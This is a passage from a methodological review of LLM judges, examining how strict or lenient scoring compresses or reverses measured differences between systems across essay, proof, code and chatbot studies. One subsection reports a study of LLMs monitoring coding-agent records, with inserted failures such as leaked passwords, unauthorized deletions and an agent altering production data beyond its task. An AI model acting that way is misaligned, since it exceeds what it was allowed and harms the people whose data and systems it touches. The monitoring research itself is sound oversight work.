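The harsh prompt lowered the four models' averages over nine criteria by 0.15 to 0.25 points. Overton reports that it also widened the score distributions, which is plausible because the neutral scores were so close to the ceiling. However, the published significance tests compare the harsh scores with the neutral ones, so a drop in level could make all of them significant even if the spread didn't grow.

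Overton's table of averages is a more useful check because he included Command A as the best performer on the sentiment task and Gemma 3 as a weak model for comparison.

| Command A's lead over Gemma 3 | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Relevance | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all nine criteria | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The harsh prompt roughly doubled the average lead, but only to 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and most of the increase came from coherence. On fluency, the lead shrank slightly. On relevance, both models still averaged 5.00, the top score, so a general instruction to be harsh did not separate them. A rubric with a more demanding description of the top score might have worked better.

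The judge was hardest on explanations from its own model, GPT-OSS, which fell from second place among the four models to last. This was almost entirely because its coherence score dropped from 4.86 to 3.63. With coherence scores excluded, the models rank in the same order under both prompts. Overton calls the drop an overreaction and doesn't know whether it would happen with other judges. It is also unclear whether the new coherence score is more accurate, because no human graded the explanations.

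This small trial used one judge and 400 texts for each of the four models. It shows that harsh scoring doesn't always shrink the measured differences between models. Harsh scoring may widen them when a neutral judge gives nearly everything full marks, though the trial doesn't show that the wider differences are real.

### An early judge that was supposed to reject when unsure

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system that writes machine-learning papers, from the idea to the finished manuscript, and an LLM reviewer that grades them under strict instructions. The prompt instructs the reviewer to be "critical and cautious" and, if a paper is bad or the reviewer is unsure, to "give it bad scores and reject it".

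The researchers tested the reviewer on 500 papers with known decisions from ICLR 2022, a large AI conference. They used either the model's own decision to accept or reject, or a cutoff on its score out of 10. The slope in the last column is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, as in the earlier formula for pass/fail judges.

| Reviewer | Decision | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Slope |
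|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Its own | 95% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Score of 8 | 20% | 61% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its own | 1% | 94% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Score of 6 | 22% | 60% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o with an example review | Its own | 4% | 76% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o with an example review | Score of 6 | 31% | 39% | 0.30 |
| Human reviewers | Their own | 17% | 52% | 0.31 |

Claude accepted almost every paper despite the instruction to reject when unsure, while GPT-4o-mini rejected almost every paper. Both reviewers were nearly useless for comparing systems. If one system's share of acceptable papers were 20 percentage points higher than another's, either reviewer would show a difference of about one point.

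Both models' scores contained more information than their decisions. A different cutoff raised the slope from 0.05 to nearly 0.2 for both, although one had been far too lenient and the other far too strict. The published tests don't include a reviewer without the strict wording, so they can't show how much that wording contributed to GPT-4o-mini's rejections.

A later LLM reviewer, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), was much more lenient than human reviewers. It combined five LLM reviews into a final decision. On papers from 2017 to 2024, it accepted 45% of those that had been rejected and rejected only 17% of those that had been accepted. Its slope was 0.38, slightly higher than that of the human reviewers. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, the slope was 0.31. The comparison with human reviewers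 is rough because their figures come from a different conference.

### Does strictness change the order or the spacing?

Evidence from other kinds of prompt changes also suggests that the order is fairly stable. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges scored proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two alternative prompts changed the level of the scores, but the rankings under different prompts correlated above 0.9. The prompts did not differ specifically in strictness, and the researchers averaged 64 scores for each solution, which removed most of the judges' inconsistency. A ranking based on one score per solution would probably be less stable.

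A stable order among hundreds of outputs doesn't guarantee a stable order between two similar systems. If a strict prompt lowers one system's scores by an extra 0.1 points because its outputs are shorter, the rank correlation across all outputs will hardly change, but that system could lose a lead of 0.05 points. A test of whether strictness changes the order should therefore compare the systems' averages as well as the individual outputs.

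A prompt may also affect a new judge differently. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, the choice of judge explained 8.7%, and the particular combination of judge and strategy explained 5.6%. Sunkavalli likewise found a 219-point spread in severity between judges given the same prompt, on the 1,000-point essay scale. So a judge that one paper calls strict because of its prompt may be more lenient than a different model given a neutral prompt in another paper.

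There is much less evidence on whether strictness changes the gaps between systems' scores. Overton's small trial found slightly wider gaps, the pass-or-fail experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model, and the large study of essays and summaries does not report the figures needed to tell. Its data could still help, because seven systems each summarized the same 100 articles. Strictness compressed the gaps if the systems' average scores differed less under the strict prompt than under the neutral one.

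## How compressed are judges' scores without a strict instruction?

Judges often compress scores even without an instruction to be strict, though the amount varies by judge and task. Most judges score essays lower than human graders do, and on some essay sets they also shrink the differences between scores. On mathematics and code, judges are more often too generous, and many scores end up near the top of the scale.

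### Twelve judges on the same essays

The most detailed evidence comes from Sunkavalli, who gave 12 judges the official rubric for essays in ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each judge scored 977 practice essays three times, on five criteria worth 200 points each. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a planned one. The next table shows six of the judges, and its halo column gives the leftover correlation between criteria, as defined earlier.

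| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Llama was the only lenient judge of the 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, with a spread of 219 points between them. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity or compression, because subtracting 200 points from every score or halving every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

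Trained human raters' average scores differ much less than the judges' do. Sunkavalli also ran 11 of the judges on 1,400 English school essays from the public ASAP collection, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven averages tend to cover a wider range than two, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the one implied by the two raters.

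This spread in severity matters less when comparing two systems, because a constant deduction lowers both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Disagreements about particular essays can still change the difference, and they account for 14.3% of the variance in the ENEM scores, nearly as much as severity (16.7%).

### Compression or noisy human scores?

The gaps described earlier, 62 points above the human graders for the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays and 216 below for the strongest, may overstate the compression. The human scores determined which essays counted as weak or strong, and those scores contain errors.

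Suppose an essay deserves 700 points but a generous grader gives it 800, which puts it in the top fifth. An accurate judge gives it 700 and appears to be 100 points too harsh. Many essays in the top fifth were graded too high like this, and many in the bottom fifth were graded too low. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, even a perfect judge would appear to score the top fifth too low and the bottom fifth too high.

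A rough calculation suggests that noise in the human scores could explain about half of the apparent compression. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so if they are roughly normally distributed, the top and bottom fifths differ by about 500 points. Suppose 70% of the variance in human scores reflects real quality and the rest is error. An accurate judge would then show a gap of about 350 points between the two groups, 150 points smaller than the human gap. The actual judges' gap was 278 points smaller. Under these assumptions, the judges' true slope is about 0.64, not the 0.45 that the raw figures suggest.

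The 70% reliability figure is a guess based on the English essays, where the two raters' scores correlated between 0.62 and 0.77. ENEM essays have only one human score each, so the reliability of those scores is unknown. If it were as low as 45%, the judges might not be compressing scores at all.

Sunkavalli handled the problem by sorting the English essays by quality with the first human rater's scores and using the second rater's scores as the reference for the judges. A lucky score from the first rater can still put an essay in the wrong group, but it doesn't affect the second rater's score. As a check, Sunkavalli compared the two human raters in the same way. On the sets where the judges appeared to compress scores, the human comparison sloped in the opposite direction, so the sorting had not created the pattern.

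The next table shows the results for the four sets of essays. The last column shows how much further the judges' scores fell below the second rater's as quality rose. Both columns give the median judge's result as a percentage of the scale.

| Essay set | Severity | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 31% | 27% |
| Set 1 | 24% | 14% |
| Set 2 | 13% | none |
| Set 8 | 7% | −8% |

All 11 judges compressed scores on sets 1 and 7. On set 8, which contains long stories, the median judge exaggerated the differences. Sunkavalli therefore treats the ENEM figures as upper bounds and concludes that compression is real but depends on the essays and the rubric.

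The sets with the harshest scoring also had the most compression, as we would expect if judges mainly took points off good essays. But four sets are too few to establish a general relationship, and all 11 judges were severe on all four sets, including the two without compression.

### Halo and the choice of judge

Halo can shrink a difference on one dimension without changing the overall score. Suppose one system is 10 points better than another on safety and equal on four other dimensions, so its average lead is 2 points. If half of each dimension score comes from the judge's general impression, and that impression matches the average, the lead on safety falls to 6 points. The system also gains a 1-point lead on each of the other four dimensions, so its average lead is still 2 points.

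Something like this could have happened in the chemical process study, where the new method led MetaGPT by similar amounts on all five dimensions. But designs that are slightly better in every respect would produce the same pattern.

It is unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people do. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, average halo was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human raters, a difference that just met the margin set in advance. However, the judges had scored Portuguese essays, while the humans had scored English ones under a different rubric. When the judges scored the same traits of the same English essays as the humans, the result reversed.

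| Halo | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the worse of the two humans on either set. But the human figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only human raters, and rose to at least 0.36 when it also included the judges. A measure that depends this much on which raters are included can't settle the question, and Sunkavalli considers it unresolved.

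In another planned test, Sunkavalli checked whether severity changes which judge looks best. Sunkavalli ranked the 12 judges by their agreement with human scores, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, then used the other half to compare the rankings before and after removing it. The correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only 0.029. Random corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107, so the test found no clear effect.

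This null result is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter. The judges' agreement scores on the full set of essays ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, so a reversal had to be more than half as large as that range to count. The test also ranks judges rather than the systems they grade, so it can't show whether a severe judge would change the order of two essay-writing systems.

### Too many high scores in mathematics

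LLM judges of mathematical proofs are often too generous. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs that five LLMs had written for university-level problems. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs from 0 to 1. The experts' scores averaged 0.795. The judge closest to the experts, GPT-5.2 Pro, averaged 0.830, and the most generous, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 0.901. The prompt called the judge a "strict academic evaluator", but this didn't prevent inflated scores.

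A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9, so the slope is again 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Judge | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 0.34 |
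| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 0.25 |

Even the best of these judges would show only about half of the true difference between two systems' pass rates, assuming its error rates were the same for both. Most of the loss comes from wrongly passed proofs, which account for 69% of it for DeepSeek-V3 and 95% for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other judges in between. If anything, these figures understate the judges' leniency, because the judges used a rubric for students that penalizes unexplained use of advanced theorems, while the human experts used a more permissive one.

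The judges also graded the proofs with the experts' more permissive rubric. Switching from that rubric to the student one lowered the average score from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so Gemini's lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.060. Gemini's larger drop may have been justified if its proofs relied more on advanced theorems.

Judges' errors also differed by field. In combinatorics, where the LLMs wrote many bad proofs, Llama 4 Maverick scored the proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, where the proofs were much better, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Compression raises scores for weak work and lowers them for strong work, but the limits of the scale also produce some of this pattern, since a judge that makes a mistake about a perfect proof can only score it too low.

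*Judging What We Cannot Solve* shows that scores can cluster near the top of the scale without ruining the ranking of solutions. Four judges used the same prompt to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The two Qwen judges, especially the larger one, gave mostly scores near 10, even though half of the solutions were wrong. The two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. The next table shows how often each judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one for the same problem, with ties counting as half.

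| Judge | Use of the scale | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Broad | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Mostly near 10 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Broad | 69% |
| Qwen3 30B | Mostly near 10 | 66% |

The larger Qwen judge ranked the solutions about as well as the GPT-OSS judges did, probably because each solution's 64 scores were averaged. A solution that averages 9.8 still ranks above one that averages 9.5, even though both would often get a 10 if scored only once.

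The researchers tested a different prompt only on the GPT-OSS judges, and the rankings stayed similar. Those judges already used a broad part of the scale, so we can't tell from this test whether a different prompt would have spread out the Qwen judges' scores.

### No room to measure an improvement

A judge that already gives a system nearly full marks can't register much improvement. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) trained a small LLM on mathematics and code, then used several scorers to measure its improvement. GRPO is a training method that has the LLM write several answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. In the main measure, the LLM gets 32 attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if the scorer accepts at least one.

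| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers | 3 programs, 2 LLM judges | 2 LLM judges |
| Solved before training | 61% to 65% | 95.5% and 96.0% |
| Measured gain, in points | 28 to 33 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

On mathematics, the LLM judges measured nearly the same gains as the programs that checked the final answers. For any one trained model, the five scorers' estimates differed by at most 1.1 points. This is evidence that LLM judges don't always compress the differences between systems, but checking a final answer against a known one is much easier than grading an essay.

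On code, the two judges considered only 17 and 19 of the 421 problems unsolved before training. The largest gain they could have measured was therefore 4 to 4.5 points, and the gains they did measure amount to between one and six problems.

Giving the LLM 32 attempts makes a ceiling more likely because one wrongly accepted answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent. If all 32 answers to a problem are wrong, the judge will accept at least one 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). The judge's errors on similar answers are probably correlated, which would lower that percentage.

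The ceiling can't fully explain the small gains on code, however. When Fetanat counted only one attempt per problem, the judges' starting scores fell to 84% and 81%, which left plenty of room for larger gains, but the scores still rose by at most 1.5 points. Either the training barely improved the LLM's code, or the judges missed the improvement.

Running the code would have helped settle this, but Fetanat found errors in the program that ran the tests and withheld its results for the trained models. Tests on two untrained LLMs suggest that leniency contributed to the high starting scores. On HumanEval, one of the two sets of code problems, the solve rates based on the stronger judge's scores were 5 to 9 points higher than those from running the tests.

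### Tied scores

Judges, whether harsh or generous, can also miss differences between similar outputs by giving them the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores. It gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%.

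The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good responses from every system and others get bad ones. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. A judge can therefore achieve a decent overall correlation by recognizing which prompts got bad responses, but this doesn't help to compare two systems that answered the same prompts.

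The slope among responses to the same prompt was 0.18. If the reference rated one response 10 points above another, GPT-5 scored it less than 2 points higher on average. This would be severe compression if the reference were exact, but errors in the reference also flatten the slope, as in the essay study. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes much of that error, so the slope between two systems' averages could be higher than 0.18. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can be a suitable check on a judge that only compares systems' averages.

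As a result, choosing the highest-scoring of four responses to a prompt found the best one only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

GPT-5 could often tell the tied responses apart when asked directly, so it had much of the information that was missing from its scores. Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs side by side, which reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs that had tied on score, one response was better according to the reference. GPT-5 chose a winner in 98% of these, with 78.5% accuracy.

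Other judges did better or worse than GPT-5. On a sample of 500 prompts, five judges had correlations between 0.23 and 0.70 among responses to the same prompt. A judge can also look accurate on a test with obvious differences and still miss most of the small ones. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the 5,000-prompt comparison, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82.

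### Sixteen judges of coding agents' failures

Judges that rate harm also understate differences, both by scoring too high and by scoring too low. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 LLMs on 2,904 records of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions into the records. The judges scored each failure from 1 to 10, where 10 is catastrophic, so a "conservative" judge in this study gives low harm scores.

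Apollo Research describes two cases in detail. In one, an agent had to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production process that changed real data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a file, although the token was public by design.

| Judge | Production run | Public token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 5 |
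| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored both failures as minor, and GPT-5.5 scored both as serious. The two judges' scores are five points apart, but each judge gave both cases the same score.

The researchers chose these two cases to illustrate disagreement, so the cases are a poor guide to the judges' usual performance. Over the whole dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation with the reference among single judges, at 0.90. GPT-5.5's scores were within 0.9 points of the reference on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest combined error in the two cases, but Apollo Research advises against using it as the only judge.

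Apollo Research also notes that models can score mild failures too high and serious ones too low. The ENEM essays showed the same pattern, and errors in the reference scores could explain part of it here too. Those scores came from several LLMs that were told which failure the researchers had inserted. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their view in 99 of 100 cases. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than either did with the reference. The two models may share a bias, or the reference may be wrong in some of the cases where they agree.

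### Is leniency or severity the more common cause?

In these studies, leniency is better documented than severity as a cause of lost differences. All seven judges of university-level proofs lost more by passing bad work than by failing good work. The Qwen judges, the code judges, and the judges in the latent-ratings study mentioned earlier also gave too many high scores. Severity is very common on essays, but the severe judges compressed scores on only two of the four English sets.

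The type of task may explain this split. A judge has to find the error in a wrong proof before it can justify a low score, so if it misses the error, it scores the proof too high. An essay has no single correct answer, and a judge can almost always find something to criticize, even in a good one.

Leniency may play a smaller role than the evidence suggests, because a ceiling is easier to notice than other kinds of compression. An average of 96% is suspicious on its own, but a judge that gives every system between 40 and 50 could be compressing large differences or accurately scoring similar work. Only a trusted reference can distinguish these cases. The essay study shows that human scores may be too noisy to serve as that reference unless each output has at least two of them.

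## Does compression change which system wins, or only by how much?

Compression usually shrinks the lead without changing which system wins, unless the two systems are close. A judge can put the systems in the wrong order, report the wrong gap between them, or make the gap too small to distinguish from noise. A study that rules out one of these problems may provide little evidence about the others.

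In the linear model, compression alone can't reverse the order, because it shrinks the higher-scoring system's lead without eliminating it. But a ceiling can reverse the order of two averages. Suppose system A produces work that deserves a 7 on every task, while system B deserves a 5 on half of the tasks and a 10 on the other half. B's average is higher, at 7.5. A judge that never gives more than 8 will give B an average of 6.5 and A an average of 7, so A wins. The judge still ranks every output correctly, but the averages reverse because the ceiling lowers only the scores of B's best work.

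### Two judges, nearly the same ranking

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users' growing emotional attachment to them. An LLM played the user in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. In the control conversations, the user showed no attachment. In the others, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, sought its affection, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. Two judges scored every reply on seven behaviors from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment), so higher scores are worse.

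| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores that were 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average in control conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Highest chatbot's average divided by the lowest's | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Significant effects of pressure, out of 24 | 22 | 12 |
| Negative effects of pressure, out of 24 | 1 | 8 |

The two judges' rankings of the eight chatbots had a correlation of 0.98. If there were no ties, this means the rankings differed only in the order of one neighboring pair. That pair was probably GPT-5.3 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, whose averages under Claude differed by only 0.01.

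The ratio fell from 7.1 to 2.4 mostly because GPT-5.2 gave higher scores than Claude, not because it severely compressed the differences. Its scores were about two-thirds of a point higher on average. Adding that amount to Claude's lowest and highest averages, 0.139 and 0.987, would reduce the ratio to about 2 without changing the gap between them. The gap in points probably didn't shrink. The published differences between the judges for each chatbot imply a gap of about 0.96 under GPT-5.2, compared with 0.85 under Claude.

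GPT-5.2 did shrink the measured effects of pressure, though. Singh and colleagues made 24 comparisons between each chatbot's scores under each of three kinds of pressure and its scores in the control conversations. With Claude as the judge, the chatbots scored significantly worse under pressure in 22 of them. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, they scored significantly worse in only 12, and in eight they scored better. The two judges' scores showed opposite effects in seven comparisons.

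Singh and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, so a rise from 0 to 1 under the Claude judge could disappear under GPT-5.2. But a floor can only shrink an effect to zero, so it can't fully explain the negative effects, where GPT-5.2 must have scored chatbots lower under pressure than in the control conversations. The wording of the scale may be responsible, because 0 is defined as maintaining a boundary and 1 as neutral. In a control conversation, the chatbot has no advance to resist, so a judge could reasonably call its replies neutral and reserve 0 for a chatbot that turns down a real advance. Six of the eight negative effects were for the two Claude chatbots, which had the lowest scores under the Claude judge.

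No human scored the conversations, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Either way, a judge that ranks systems reliably may still give a poor estimate of how much a change in conditions affects each system.

A high correlation between judges across very different systems is also weak evidence that they agree about similar ones. Across all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. Within a single chatbot's conversations, the correlation averaged only 0.47, and it was generally lowest for the chatbots whose scores varied least. The judges agreed well on large differences, which were common between chatbots.

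### Full marks or partial credit

A change in the scoring rule can also change scores greatly while leaving the ranking almost the same. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected the results of AI agents on 30 benchmarks for *Messier*. On three of these, each task has several checks, such as whether a document contains a required point. The researchers scored the same runs under an all-pass rule, which gives credit only if the agent passes every check, and a partial-credit rule, which gives credit equal to the share of checks passed.

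| Benchmark | Agents | All-pass | Partial credit | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.986 |

On HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, the all-pass rule behaves like an extremely strict judge, and nearly every run scores zero. About 8% of runs passed at least 80% of their checks but got the same zero as runs that passed none. Yet the agents finished in almost the same order under both rules.

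With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 is what we would get if one rule tied two neighboring agents and the two rankings otherwise matched. That is good agreement, but the all-pass ranking is based on very few successes. If each agent attempted each of the 1,000 tasks at most once, a rate of 0.17% means fewer than ten successes across all five agents. One or two more successes for a weak agent could change the order.

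With 18 agents, the correlation can be 0.986 even if seven separate pairs of neighbors in the ranking swap places. Someone choosing between two neighboring agents could therefore get a different answer from each rule. Krsteski and colleagues caution that their samples are too small for general conclusions about how scoring rules affect rankings.

The strict prompts for essays and summaries discussed earlier also barely changed the rank correlation with human scores, and Sunkavalli found no clear effect of severity on which judge looked best. Neither result shows whether two similar systems keep their order.

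### When the order does change

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found much less stable rankings among twelve models that answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall scored the same answers under three rules. Under the strict rule, a program compares each answer with a reference text and fails many correct answers that are worded or formatted differently. Under the judge-only rule, a small Microsoft model, phi4-mini, decides whether the answer is correct. The combined rule accepts an answer if either the program or the judge does. The program alone scored the yes-or-no questions under all three rules.

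The next table shows five of the models, with their ranks in brackets. Tied models share a rank.

| Model | Strict | Judge only | Either accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1) | 89.7% (9) | 96.6% (5) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3) | 88.7% (10) | 98.0% (1) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6) | 87.2% (11) | 94.1% (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10) | 94.8% (1) | 96.6% (5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12) | 92.4% (7) | 98.0% (1) |
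| Gap between best and worst of all twelve | 14.5 points | 7.6 points | 3.9 points |

Here the most lenient rule compresses the scores most. The combined rule can only raise a score, and a model that fails more questions has more failures for the judge to overturn. If a model's strict score is s and the judge overturns a share r of its failures, the combined score is

s + r(1 − s).

If r is the same for two models, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − r) times its original size. With r = 0.9, a gap of 14.5 points would become about 1.5 points.

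Excluding yes-or-no questions, the judge overturned 94% of DeepSeek's failures and 80% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Equal rates would have shrunk the gap but kept the order. DeepSeek had 99 such failures and gained 93 correct answers, or 23 points, while Gemini had 35 and gained 28, or 7 points. The 16-point difference turned DeepSeek's 14.5-point deficit into a 1.5-point lead. Once compression shrinks a gap to a tenth of its size, a modest difference in overturn rates can reverse the order.

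Some of DeepSeek's gain is probably undeserved. Pall reviewed a sample of answers on which phi4-mini and another judge disagreed. The sample included 14 of DeepSeek's failures. Of these, phi4-mini had accepted 10, and Pall rejected 7 of those 10. Because the sample contains only disputed answers, we can't infer from it how many of the 93 overturned failures were correct.

The strict and judge-only rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with only twelve models. Compression can't explain this, because compressing the strict scores uniformly would keep their order. The two rules measure different things, since the strict rule rewards the right format as well as the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently lost many points on format. The strict ranking may be more useful to a company whose software reads the answers automatically, because that software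 depends on the format. The judge also makes errors, and it rejected between 2.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 13.5% (LLaMA-3.3-70B) of the answers that the program had accepted.

Many of the changes in rank involve small gaps. Under the judge-only rule, the top eight models are within 2.5 points of each other, or ten questions. Pall also varied the limit on how much rounding the judge should allow in numerical answers. When the limit changed from 1% to none, LLaMA-3.3-70B moved from tenth place to third. Across the three limits tested, seven of the twelve models moved at least four places, but the gap between the best and worst models stayed between 7.6 and 9.1 points.

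### Is the gap larger than the noise?

Even if a judge puts two systems in the right order, their scores may be too close for anyone to know that the order is right. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested how precisely judges can rank ten models. Four judges compared each model's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, with those of a fixed baseline model. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature 0.

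The ten models form nine neighboring pairs in the ranking. To find out which pairs the test could separate, Ayyagari drew thousands of random samples of the prompts, picked one of the ten verdicts for each comparison, and recalculated the scores. A pair counts as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. Ayyagari then repeated the analysis, once varying only the prompts and once varying only the verdicts.

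| Judge | Chance that two runs disagree on a verdict | Unresolved pairs, only prompts vary | Only verdicts vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always repeated its verdicts but left seven of the nine pairs unresolved, and no other judge left more. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, Gemini left four pairs unresolved. These counts also depend on how similar the ten models are, so they don't carry over to other leaderboards.

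The source of the noise matters because compression shrinks the real variation between prompts along with the gap between systems, but may not shrink the judge's own randomness. Arena-Hard uses pairwise comparison, so it is only a rough guide to pointwise scoring, where the judge's randomness may matter more.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured that randomness by having two small OpenAI judges score two responses to each of 29 tasks from 1 to 10, 50 times per response. Differences between a judge's scores for the same response accounted for 44.7% of the variance. A single score had a margin of error of ±1.2 points, but the average scores of the two responses to a task differed by only 0.19 points under one judge and 0.36 under the other. A judge that gives one response an 8 and the other a 9 might well reverse them next time.

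When the judge scored the same response repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single scores has a margin of error of about ±1.7 points. For the difference between two systems' averages over 500 tasks, the margin of error from the judge's randomness is about ±0.07 points, assuming that its errors are independent.

The 44.7% figure is also specific to this test. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, and ran the judges at a temperature of 1, which makes their output more random. If the quality of the responses had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same randomness would have made up only about 8% of the variance. If a judge then halved those differences in its scores without becoming more consistent, the share would rise to about 26%. When noise makes up a large share of the variance, the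 judge may be erratic, it may compress scores, or the responses may really be similar.

Repeating the same judgments doesn't show whether another judge would agree. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five models on Arena-Hard were the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. But Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Ayyagari also tested 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, on three benchmarks. Twelve held in every run with Gemini, but only eight held in every run with every judge. On Arena-Hard, a length limit cut some of the models' answers short, and part of the disagreement there may come from how the judges treated unfinished answers.

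### A second judge that kept the winner

Researchers could show how uncertain one system's lead is by reporting it under two judges. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They trained a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview psychiatric patients and compared it with the untrained model in 127 simulated interviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main judge, and a judge from a different company then scored both systems.

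| Judge | Trained | Untrained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.564 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.443 | 0.278 | 0.165 |
| Difference between judges | 0.121 | 0.016 | 0.105 |

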